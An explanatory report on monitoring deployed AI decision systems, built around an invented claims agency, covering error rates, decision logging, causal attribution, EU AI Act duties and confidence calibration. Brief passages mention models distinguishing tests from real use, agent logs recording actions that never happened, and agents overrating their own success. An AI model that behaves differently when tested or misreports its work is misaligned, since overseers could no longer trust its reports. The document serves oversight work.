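# Monitoring the decisions of deployed AI systems: what it shows about confidence, population effects and harm

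## What AI systems decide and what their operators can see

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring it repeatedly after it goes into use. Operators need to do this because AI systems now make very large numbers of decisions that people used to make one at a time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists processing refunds, screening job applications and managing infrastructure among the ordinary work of AI agents, which are systems that act through other software. Here, a decision is any output or action of an AI system that changes something for a person or in another system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The developer, often a different company, is the organisation that built it.

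In an invented example, an agency that pays out on claims uses an AI system to settle 1,000,000 of them a month. The system approves 850,000 and denies 150,000. Of the denials, 6,000 (4%) are wrong, but the agency does not know this. Its staff can review 5,000 cases a month. Claimants who file in a minority language account for 20,000 of the claims and 3,000 of the denials.

Checking all one million claims a month would take about 520 full-time reviewers. At five minutes a claim, the work comes to 83,333 hours, and a full-time reviewer works about 160 hours a month. Reading only the denials would still take 12,500 hours, or 78 reviewers. The 5,000 cases that staff can review make up one claim in 200 and take 417 hours, the work of two or three people. Five minutes is optimistic, since a reviewer who has to phone the claimant or order a document will need longer.

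US health insurers use some form of automation on millions of claims a year. According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), AI systems can help make coverage decisions, often without any human involvement. KFF, a health policy research organisation, cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states in which 84% reported using AI or machine learning. That figure includes disease management and many other uses, so it does not measure how many denials automated systems issue on their own.

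### From the claim to its consequences

A decision passes through five stages. For a claim, the input is the claim form and its attachments. The output might be "deny" with a reason code. In the action stage, software records the refusal in the payment ledger and sends a letter. The immediate outcome is that the claimant gets no money and either appeals or drops the matter. Later consequences might include missed rent, a loan or a postponed treatment. Errors can occur at any stage. For example, a correct output leads to a wrong action if the payment software matches it to the wrong account.

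| Link | In the claims case | Developer sees | Deployer sees | Affected person sees | Regulator sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Form, attachments, payment history | Only if it hosts the model or the contract allows it | Yes | What they sent, not what the system read | On request, where the law allows |
| Output | "Deny", with a reason code | Only if it hosts the model or the contract allows it | Yes | Whatever the letter repeats | On request, where the law allows |
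| Action | Ledger entry and letter | Rarely | Yes, if the payment and mail software keeps records | The letter | On request, where the law allows |
| Immediate outcome | No payment; an appeal or none | No | Appeals and payments | Their own case | Complaints |
| Later consequence | Missed rent, debt, postponed treatment | No | Rarely | Their own case | Complaints, surveys, press reports |

How much a developer sees depends on who runs the model. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts post-release information into three kinds: how companies build a model into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents and effects follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the same division. The company that hosts a model usually holds the integration data, and the company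 behind the application holds the usage data. Hosts process usage data too, but their customers expect them to treat it as private. Information about effects has to come from other sources, such as incident reports or surveys of the people affected. If an agency runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines, the developer might see none of this information.

In health insurance, the companies that develop AI systems are routinely separate from those that deploy them. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* describes a busy market in which AI vendors sell insurers tools for deciding whether to pay for the care a doctor recommends. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns developers to track a system's stability after release, and the organisations that adopt it to monitor whether it is safe in daily clinical work. It warns that data silos may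 hinder this monitoring, which matters because a drop in accuracy seen by the developer and a run of odd cases seen by the hospital may come from the same fault.

The deployer has the best view of the middle of the chain, but that view is incomplete. An agent's log contains the steps and tool outputs that the agent recorded about itself. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that the log does not show what the programs started by the agent actually did, so the agency's log may contain "letter sent" when the mail program sent nothing. Further down the chain, the agency depends on people to tell it what happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Engineers can at least set alarms for faults in cloud services, but a wrong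 denial leaves the same trace in the ledger as a right one, so a claims agency has little reason to expect its own alarms to catch a larger share of errors.

A claimant knows the full consequences of their own case but almost nothing about the other 999,999. Some claimants may not know that an AI system was involved. According to KFF, only a few US states, including Utah, legally require insurers to tell enrollees that they use AI in these reviews.

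Regulators' access varies just as much. In Texas the insurance commissioner may inspect an automated system for reviewing care at any time. Elsewhere regulators may have to rely on what companies send them. In discussing the EU's AI Act, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that periodic reports can be accurate when filed and still miss the most consequential effects of an agent in use. For systems on the open market, regulators also have sources that don't depend on company disclosure, including user reports and outside research (*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026). These sources are more likely to pick up failures that somebody notices, and a claimant who accepts a wrong denial doesn't report it.

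### The basic terms

Calling a denial wrong assumes that someone could establish the right answer. An outcome label is later information that establishes it, such as an appeal panel's ruling that overturns the denial. Labels are costly and slow to obtain after deployment, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes for health care. If labels take a time τ to arrive, then at time t an operator can calculate accuracy only for decisions made up to t − τ, which *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) calls the label frontier. If the agency's appeals take 90 days, the newest error rate it can calculate in June is for decisions made in March.

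A denial counts as the "positive" result, since the system is there to pick out claims that the agency should not pay. A false positive is a payable claim that the system denies, and the agency has 6,000 of these a month. A false negative is a claim that the system pays although the rules exclude it. The agency does not know how many of either kind it has, but false negatives will be harder to count because people seldom appeal against money they have received.

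The 6,000 wrong denials are 4% of all denials, 0.6% of all claims, and about 0.7% of the claims that deserved payment. At most 856,000 claims deserved payment, counting the 850,000 that the system approved and the 6,000 that it wrongly denied. The 0.7% figure is the false positive rate in the textbook sense. A vendor could correctly quote 0.7% for the same errors for which a claimants' lawyer could correctly quote 4%.

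The base rate connects the two numbers. It is how common something is in the whole population, regardless of what the system returns. In the agency's case 144,000 denials are correct, so at least 14.4% of all claims are unpayable, and every false negative raises that share. Suppose instead that only 1% of claims were unpayable and the false positive rate stayed at 0.7%. The system would wrongly deny about 6,930 of the 990,000 payable claims. Even if it caught all 10,000 unpayable ones, 41% of its denials would be wrong. A system's denials can therefore become far less reliable when the mix of claims changes, even if its false positive rate stays the same.

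A segment is a part of the affected population that shares some feature, such as an age band, a region or a language. The minority-language segment makes up 2% of the agency's claims, and the system denies 15% of them, the same rate as for all claims. The segment's denials could still be wrong more often. If 600 of its 3,000 denials were wrong, its error rate among denials would be 20%, while the overall rate could still be 4%.

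Distribution shift is a change in the cases a system receives, or in the relation between a case and its right answer. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* distinguishes several forms, any of which could affect the agency. Here, X is the contents of a claim and Y is the right answer to it.

- In covariate drift, P(X) changes while the right answer to any given claim stays the same. The agency opens an online portal, and younger people start to file.
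- In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes. Parliament amends the eligibility rules, and a claim that was payable in December is not payable in January.
- In label shift, P(Y) changes. After a storm, a larger share of claims is payable.

To an outside observer, data corruption can look much like a change in the rules. If a scanner starts dropping decimal points, the recorded amounts change but the rules do not, and retraining the system on the new data would only build the fault into the model. An alarm based only on the error rate may not distinguish a broken scanner, which needs repair, from a change in the law, which requires a new model.

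### Testing, audits and incident reports

Before launch, the agency would run its system on old claims whose right answers it already knows. Sidhu and colleagues write that such pre-release testing is limited because testers work in controlled settings and look for failures they can anticipate. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. For a claims system, the bigger problem is probably that next year's claims will differ from last year's.

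In an audit, roughly as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define it in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims about itself, and assures others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. They also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) draw their requirements for an audit from aerospace: independent outside auditors, a traceable process under a set standard, and evidence from the same level as the fault, so that a fault of the whole system requires a test of the whole system. An auditor who examined only the agency's model, for example, would not find the payment software that credits the wrong account. AI audits often fall short of these requirements. Davis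 and colleagues reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model, and nearly two-thirds proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. They also cite a count in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system.

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body or authority. Reporting begins with an event, but the rules differ on which events qualify. Sidhu and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act requires harm that has already happened, while the public AI Incident Database also accepts near misses. They list how to count harm that one model spreads across many people as an open problem, so the agency's 6,000 wrong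 denials could count as one incident, as 6,000 or as none.

Unlike these, monitoring is done repeatedly, on live decisions, whether or not anything seems wrong. The agency can learn from it that there is an incident to report, or that last spring's audit no longer describes the system in use.

### NIST's survey of the field

In practice people do not separate these activities so neatly, and the best evidence is a US government survey of monitoring. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) carried it out for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which published it in March as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside experts and a larger one with 157 attendees. These figures add up to 216, but Rao and colleagues give a total of over 250 elsewhere. They also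 reviewed 87 papers, starting from 23 and following citations and attendees' suggestions, with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the attendees' remarks by theme, working from notes because nobody recorded the sessions.

Out of this material came six categories of monitoring.

| Category | What it measures | A question for the claims agency |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | What share of denials is wrong? |
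| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | How many claims wait while the system is down? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Do claimants understand the denial letter? |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Do forged documents get through? |
| Compliance | Whether the system keeps to laws, standards and guidelines | Does each letter give the reasons that the law requires? |
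| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide downstream effects | Do denials push claimants in one region into debt? |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, a mistranslated letter to a minority-language claimant could fall under at least three of them. Operational and compliance monitoring drew less comment than the other categories. Security took up a larger share of the literature than of the workshop discussion, while human factors took up a smaller share.

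Their main finding is that people across the industry agree monitoring is needed, but best practices, validated methods and common terms are still at an early stage. One attendee said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." For functionality, practitioners mostly wanted better methods and lacked reliable reference answers to check outputs against, while for compliance they were less sure what to look for. Other complaints, common to all six categories, included a lack of trusted guidelines, poor sharing of information between companies, and cost.

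A survey of this kind is good evidence of what practitioners find hard. It can't be used to estimate how often monitoring fails or which problem does the most damage, because NIST invited the attendees to the smaller workshops and its own specialists chose the papers that seeded the review. The confusion over terms, though, also appears outside the survey. Attendees asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and a few months later *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) presented NIST's six categories of monitoring as six kinds of audit. The names alone therefore don't show whether an agency that pays for an audit and one that pays for monitoring are buying the same service.

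According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* (November 2026), NIST plans to examine how logging and monitoring should change so that organisations can detect and investigate AI incidents. Separate work could establish common concepts for tracing and observing what AI systems do. The road map sets no deadlines.

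## Recording each decision

An agency can calculate error rates only for decisions it has recorded. Most organisations seem to keep logs, which automatically record what a system received, did and returned. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 87% said their organisation automatically records information about the system. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that many existing logs hold enough to replay a decision but too little to judge it. To judge a denial, an investigator also has to know what data was available, which threshold applied and whether anyone could have intervened.

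### One denied claim

Suppose a claimant applies for housing support and attaches a payslip for 2,140.50 a month. The income limit is 2,500, so the claim is payable. But the scanner drops the decimal point, so the system reads 214,050 and denies the claim. A usable record of this invented decision might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision key | D-118204, repeated on the ledger entry, the letter and any appeal |
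| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:42:07 |
| Input as the system saw it | Monthly income 214050; fingerprint of the payslip file |
| Model and configuration | Claims model 4.2, instructions version 17, scanner software 9.1 |
| Retrieved documents | Eligibility rules in force from 1 January 2026; payment history, read at 10:42:05 |
| Tool calls | Read payslip, look up household, write ledger entry, send letter, each with the result it returned |
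| Score and threshold | 0.97 that the claim is unpayable; the system denies at 0.80 or above |
| Probability of this action | 1.00 (fixed rule) |
| Human intervention | None; the clerk on duty could stop the letter until 18:00 |
| Outcome | Blank at first; on 1 June 2026 the appeal panel overturns the denial |

The agency's archive contains a correct payslip, so the scanner error is visible only in the input as the system received it. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from the file. An auditor can use it later to confirm that a document is the one the system received, but can't use it to recover a deleted payslip. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) accepts a hash in place of the full content if the content remains retrievable for as long as the agency has to keep the record.

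Version numbers let the agency check whether errors began with an update. They matter most when another company runs the model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) lists as a risk to examine model updates that the company building on the model doesn't control. It also finds that EU law gives such companies only high-level documentation, while the detailed specification goes to authorities. An agency in this position could run the same few hundred old claims every day and watch for answers that change when no update has been announced.

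The retrieved documents show whether the system applied the rules in force on the day of the decision. Mahale also wants a record of when they were read, because a rerun against today's database would use different data from the original decision. The tool calls help to locate a fault between the system's output and the resulting action, such as a ledger entry in the wrong account.

For thresholds, Solozobov gives the example of a payment that scores 0.72 for fraud risk, just under the review threshold of 0.75. The payment goes through and turns out to be fraudulent. An investigator needs both the score and the threshold to investigate whether the model scored the payment badly or the threshold was wrong for payments of that type. The claims agency could use the same two fields to count how many denied claims would have been approved at a threshold of 0.98, without running the model again.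 Finding out whether a score of 0.97 can be trusted requires separate testing of the model's confidence.

The probability of an action is how likely the system was to take it, regardless of whether the action was right. Here it is 1.00 because a fixed rule denies every claim that scores 0.80 or more. If the agency sent a random one in 50 of those claims to a clerk instead, the probability of each automatic denial would be 0.98. Analysts could use these probabilities to correct their estimates for how the system selected cases, but the probabilities would be hard to reconstruct if they weren't recorded at the time.

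The entry for human intervention includes a deadline because "none" on its own is ambiguous. Janssen (2026) points out in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a bare log shows that an action happened, but not whether a person had the authority and the time to stop it. Solozobov concedes that even when a clerk does step in, the record cannot show whether the override was considered or just a formality.

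The decision key links all this to the panel's ruling of 1 June, which the appeals database records only as an overturned denial. The agency can then trace the error to scanner software 9.1 and search for every other claim in which that version read an implausible income.

### Checking the log against the ledger

A log that omits some decisions can distort every figure the agency calculates from it. The payment ledger is a useful check because the agency has its own reasons to keep it accurate. Suppose that in one month the ledger holds 850,000 payments and 150,000 refusals, while the log holds 849,700 approvals and 149,100 denials. The log is 99.88% complete overall, but it is missing 0.035% of approvals and 0.6% of denials, so a denial is about 17 times as likely to be missing as an approval.

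Totals can also hide errors that cancel out, so the agency should match entries by decision key. Suppose that 400 of the logged denials are duplicates, which the software wrote when it retried a failed connection. Then 1,300 denials have no record. If 780 of those concern claimants who file in a minority language, the log lacks 26% of that segment's 3,000 denials. An error rate for the segment would be based on the other 2,220 and could be badly wrong if the fault that lost the records also affected the decisions.

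The log and the ledger should each be checked for entries missing from the other. A refusal that appears only in the ledger means that a person or system denied a claim without logging it. If a denial is in the log but not the ledger, the output never took effect. Some entries will have the same key but different content, such as an approval in the log and a refusal in the ledger.

If the system drops a claim without paying or refusing it, the claim appears in neither place. To find dropped claims, the agency has to start from the number of claims received. It should check the number of logged letters against the mail company's count, since an agent can log a letter that nobody sent. It should also count blank fields, because a record with no threshold will still match the ledger.

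Practitioners surveyed by Chappidi and colleagues described checks that included reconciliation reports. Of those surveyed, 16% said their organisation had found problems in its records, including missing details and inconsistencies that nobody could reconcile. The true share with problems is probably higher, because organisations that don't check their records won't find any.

### One decision, many steps

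The record above treats the denial as a single event. An agent might reach it in 30 steps, reading documents with one company's software, reasoning with another's model and paying through a bank. Solozobov compared four types of system on six groups of fields: context, logic, boundaries with other systems, quality indicators, human overrides and timing. The design of a fixed-rule system fills five of the six groups automatically, while an agent's design fills none. These scores come from analysing designs rather than measuring live systems, but the reasons behind them are plausible. An agent's decision is spread over many steps, the evidence is held in separate systems, and it becomes unclear who is responsible for what.

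Some violations arise only from how separate steps are connected. Janssen describes one agent that is allowed to read confidential papers about a deal and another that is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. A breach occurs if information from the papers reaches a message, but a list of actions and times can't show whether this happened, even if the log is tamper-evident. Janssen argues that a record can support such a legal finding only if it labels events in the law's categories and captures how one event derives from another. So far this argument rests on logic alone. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three expert panels would work from different kinds of record, but reports no results.

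Mahale's specification first requires every step to carry the identifier of the run, the step's position in the run and the identifier of the step whose output it used. If several companies take part, they use a common key, and the documentation names who holds which part of the record. The agency cannot arrange this alone, so it would have to write it into its contracts.

### Finding the step that mattered

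Even a complete list of steps doesn't reveal which one caused the denial. Mahale shows why with an artificial chain of four steps, each of which chooses 0 or 1.

- Step 0 tosses a fair coin. Nothing uses the result, so the step is inert.
- Step 1, a retrieval, tosses a fair coin and feeds the outcome.
- Step 2 is another inert coin toss.
- Step 3, a tool call, copies step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise reverses it.

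The outcome is y = 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₃, where a₁ and a₃ are the choices at steps 1 and 3. In the run that Mahale examines, the choices at steps 0 to 3 were 0, 1, 1 and 1, so y = 1. To measure the effect of a step, an analyst repeats the choice at that step many times and subtracts the actual outcome from the average new outcome. The result depends on what the later steps do after each new choice.

Under the marginal total effect, every later step also chooses again. Repeating step 0 makes step 1 toss its coin again, so y averages 0.5 and the effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. Repeating step 1 also gives −0.50. Step 0 is inert, and its measured effect comes entirely from the new coin toss at step 1. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal on every run of this chain, so more reruns would not separate them.

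The second measure uses common random numbers: each later step reuses the random number it drew in the original run. Repeating step 0 now changes nothing, because step 1 reuses its original toss. Repeating step 1 can still change y, because step 3 originally drew 0.770, which is below 0.9, so it copies whatever step 1 chooses. y then becomes 0 or 1 with equal chance.

| Step | Role | Later steps choose afresh | Later steps reuse their random numbers | Later actions held fixed |
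|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Inert | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2 | Inert | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The last column shows the direct effect. With step 3 held at 1, repeating step 1 gives an average y of 0.75, so half of step 1's effect is direct and the other half passes through the tool call.

To distinguish the inert step from the decisive one, the agency must have recorded, for every step, the key from which the software generated its random number. The key must depend only on the run, the step and the repetition number. If it depends on the order of calls, a rerun draws different numbers and the second measure turns into the first without any warning. According to Mahale, meeting this requirement takes no extra effort at design time but is impossible afterwards.

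Replaying a language model's decision requires a more detailed record. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with random sampling switched off, produced 80 different texts because server load altered the calculation. The record therefore also needs the exact software and hardware versions and, ideally, the probabilities from which the model drew each word, though these are expensive to record. The replay must also block any step that would send money again, and record that it was blocked.

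A step can have a direct effect on the outcome even when the second measure is zero. In about one run in ten, step 3 draws a number above 0.9 and reverses step 1. The outcome is then 0.5a₁ + 0.5(1 − a₁), which is 0.5 whatever step 1 chooses. Step 1's direct effect is 0.25 in size, but its total effect is zero because the two paths cancel. Exact cancellation requires equal weights, and Mahale found none at five other weightings, but unequal weights can still make the total effect misleadingly small. An analyst can use the recorded random numbers to recognise these runs.

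The method also gives zero for any step without randomness, because repeating the step always produces the same choice. The agency's threshold rule has no randomness, so the method would assign it no effect, even though it turns every high score into a denial. Mahale calls such a zero "the absence of a measurement" and wants analysts to report how often repeating the step changed its action.

Two sound methods can also identify different steps as the cause. An earlier rule by Jaineet Shah selects the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, which was the tool call in all 60 of Mahale's test runs. Mahale's measure selects the step with the largest effect under common random numbers, which was the retrieval in 52 of those runs. An agency that reports a cause should therefore state whether it means the step where the outcome became fixed, as in Shah's rule, or the step whose choice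 made the difference, as in Mahale's measure. All of these results come from artificial chains. Mahale published a plan for testing ordinary logs against a live regulated system but had no such system to test, so nobody can yet quantify how often those logs identify the wrong step.

### Why the system's explanation is not proof

Asking the system why it denied the claim is no substitute for these records, because its answer is another output and can be plausible but wrong. An explanation written after the decision cannot have caused it. One written beforehand might have influenced the decision, but the text alone isn't enough to establish that it did. In the example, the system would probably cite an income above the limit. That answer is consistent with what the system read, but it would lead the claimant to look for a fault in the payslip instead of the scanner.

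The agency can test a stated reason by changing only that item and running the decision again. If the system still denies the claim with an income of 2,140.50, the income was not necessary for the denial. The test requires the recorded input, versions and documents, so an incomplete log limits how well the agency can check the explanation. Examining the model's internal workings is also difficult, because the conclusion can depend on the method of analysis. In a companion study that Mahale cites, a conclusion about a model's internal workings flipped for 73.2% of the pairs of analysis choices compared, although experts could defend each choice.

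### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products. The Act calls the developer the "provider".

| Article | Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Developer | Build the system so that it can log events automatically over its lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
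| 19 | Developer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | As for Article 12 |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor operation on the basis of the instructions for use and inform the developer where relevant; on reason to suspect a risk, alert the developer or distributor and the authority, and suspend use | As for Article 12 |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, at least six months unless other law provides otherwise | As for Article 12 |
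| 72 | Developer | Run a monitoring system and plan after release, with data on performance over the system's lifetime | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain certain decisions to affected people on request | 2 August 2026 |

The later dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July. According to the law firm Steptoe, it entered into force on 27 July and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26. Articles 72 and 86 are outside those sections. The Commission must still issue guidance on Article 72, with a template for the monitoring plan, by 2 September 2027.

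Article 12 is vague about what logs must contain. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* lists three purposes that logged events must serve: spotting risks or substantial modifications, supporting the developer's monitoring under Article 72, and supporting the deployer's monitoring under Article 26(5). It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. A benefits agency could therefore comply without recording a threshold or a random number.

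The retention rules have gaps too. The European Commission's *Article 26* page confirms that deployers need to keep only the logs "under their control", so when several companies are involved, there may be no one who holds the whole record. Financial institutions follow the record-keeping rules of their own sector. Keeping logs for six months would cover the agency's 90-day appeals, but the agency could delete the record of 3 March in early September, before a lawsuit the following year. Mahale notes that developers, by contrast, must keep technical documentation for ten years.

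Under Article 86, if a decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider adverse, they have the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers nearly all Annex III uses. Mahale counts roughly 16 months in which the right exists but no duty to keep the underlying log applies. A deployer might dispute that the right applies during those months, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed Section 1. Mahale also accepts that Article 86 doesn't require anyone to identify which component caused a decision, which is the question in the four-step chain.

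### The logging standards

Technical standards could fill in what Article 12 leaves open. The international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached the final-draft stage by 5 June, according to Smith (2026) in *Two standards, one architecture*. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, now cites it as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests publication this year, but still lists the European version as a final draft.

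VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association, summarises the December 2025 draft. Under the draft, logs cover routine operation, automated monitoring and human interventions, and their entries include error codes, retries, fallbacks, timestamps and component identifiers. The draft sets no fixed format, but an annex gives a sample data structure. These fields would help an engineer diagnose a crash, but a system that wrongly denies an application usually produces no error code.

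Following ISO/IEC 24970 would not by itself create a legal presumption that a system complies with Article 12. A European standard that refers to it, EN 18229-1, is meant to do that, and CEN-CENELEC put a draft out for comment in May (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption arises only after the Commission has reviewed the finished standard and the EU's Official Journal has listed it. Mahale also found that the Commission asked only that the standard cover the elements of Article 12, which leaves the drafters working from the vague text they were supposed to make precise.

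### Privacy and the effects of being recorded

A full record of a denied claim also contains personal data about the claimant, including income, household and payment history. At a million claims a month, six months of logs hold 6 million such records. Mahale would keep them for as long as the technical documentation, which would mean 120 million records after ten years. He leaves open whether EU data protection law allows this. According to VDE's summary, the draft logging standard reserves long-term storage for records that the law requires and restricts who may read or delete them.

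Chappidi and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that record-keeping changes the work it records. They call this "accountability capture". In their survey, 22% of respondents said that employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began, and 23% reported attempts to resist or evade it. One respondent described colleagues who altered data in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. In a claims agency, a clerk who knows that managers count overrides might let doubtful denials stand, which would make the system look in the log as if it rarely needs correcting.

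Of the 58 respondents who saw changes in their organisation, 50 called them positive, and some described colleagues becoming more careful, so the survey doesn't support keeping fewer records across the board. The percentages are a rough guide, because the respondents were people with software experience recruited online, and most had been in their role for five years or less. Only 18% worried about the reuse of recorded data, perhaps because the survey covered the people who keep such records, not the claimants described in them.

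The privacy risk also differs greatly between fields. Versions, thresholds and random-number keys reveal little about a claimant and take little space, so the agency has good reason to record them for every decision. Inputs and retrieved documents are more sensitive, but they exposed the scanner error. Solozobov's scheme allows some decisions to have fuller records than others. The agency could keep full records of all 150,000 denials and a random 1% of approvals, which comes to 158,500 a month instead of a million. It would then have full records of only 8,500 approvals in which to look for wrong payments. To deal with the audit trick, it could store every correction as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one, so that both the change and its reversal stay visible.

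## Recording the system's confidence and checking it

The system recorded a confidence of 0.97 that the wrongly denied claim was unpayable. One error does not show that the score is unreliable, because a system that is right on 97% of the claims it scores at 0.97 will still be wrong on 3 in 100. To learn how far it can trust a 0.97, the agency has to compare many such scores with the right answers. It also needs to know how the software calculated the score.

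### Where the number comes from

A system's confidence in a decision is the estimated probability that the decision is right, either stated by the system or computed by software from its outputs. The agency's claims model is a classifier, which sorts cases into fixed categories and gives each category a score. If the score for denial is 0.97 and the model denies the claim, its confidence in the denial is 0.97. If the score for denial is 0.10 and the model approves the claim, its confidence in the approval is 0.90. Producing these scores takes no extra computation. However, even a classifier that sorts cases well can produce scores that are too high or too low.

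A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each candidate token. If the answer is a single word such as "deny", the probability of that word can serve as the confidence. A longer answer has many probabilities, and the analyst has to average them or pick one. Customers often can't see these probabilities. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most interfaces to the leading models don't return them.

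An operator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This stated confidence works with any model and any kind of answer, so it is often the only confidence figure an operator can get.

The other common source is agreement between repeated runs. If the operator runs the same case ten times and eight runs deny the claim, the confidence is 0.8. Ten runs cost ten times as much, and the method works poorly for long programs or agent tasks, where no two runs match exactly. It also can't expose an error that every run shares, such as the misread payslip, which would lead all ten runs to deny the claim.

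The log should record the source of each confidence figure and, for stated confidence, the exact wording of the prompt that asked for it. A change in that wording could move the average by several points while the decisions stay the same.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if the share of right decisions at each level matches the level, so that 90% of the decisions at 0.90 are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts the decisions into bins by confidence and calculates

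ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of decisions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose clerks have established the right answer for 1,000 of the agency's denials, all of which score at least 0.80.

| Score | Denials | Mean confidence | Right | Share right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80–0.85 | 50 | 0.82 | 36 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
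| 0.85–0.90 | 50 | 0.88 | 41 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| 0.90–0.95 | 100 | 0.91 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.95–1.00 | 800 | 0.97 | 793 | 0.991 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.952 | 960 | 0.960 | | 0.026 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.026. The system is overconfident at low scores and slightly underconfident at the highest scores. These errors partly cancel, so mean confidence differs from accuracy by only 0.008.

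The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Researchers typically use ten equal bins from 0 to 1. These denials would fall into only two of them, and the ECE would be 0.024. Two ECE figures are comparable only if the analysts used the same bins. Calculating the ECE also requires the clerks' answers, because analysts can't tell from confidence data alone how many decisions were right.

### Discrimination

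A calibrated confidence score may still be useless for telling right decisions from wrong ones. The ability to tell them apart is called discrimination, and its standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means every right decision has higher confidence than every wrong one.

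A system might issue five denials. Three are right, with confidence 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and two are wrong, with 0.96 and 0.95. The right denial scores higher in all six possible pairs of a right and a wrong denial, so AUROC is 1. Yet mean confidence is 0.97 and only 60% of the denials are right. An operator who trusted the scores would review none of them, but reviewing everything below 0.965 would catch both errors. If the wrong denial at 0.96 had scored 0.985, the right denial would score higher in only four of the six pairs and AUROC would fall to 0.67.

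Confidence scores can also be calibrated but fail to separate correct denials from incorrect ones. If all five denials have a confidence of 0.60, the ECE is zero but the AUROC is 0.5.

With enough labelled cases, an operator can repair calibration by fitting a curve that converts scores into observed success rates. But a conversion that keeps the scores in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that encountered this limit. Three models attempted 100 programming tasks, then a second agent built on the same model reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it worked.

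| Model | Mean predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Rescaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-5.2-Codex from 0.42 to 0.01. But because the confidence scores rank successes above failures only weakly, the calibrated figures have to stay close to the overall success rate of 35% for almost every task, so a user would learn how often the agent fails but very little about which tasks it failed.

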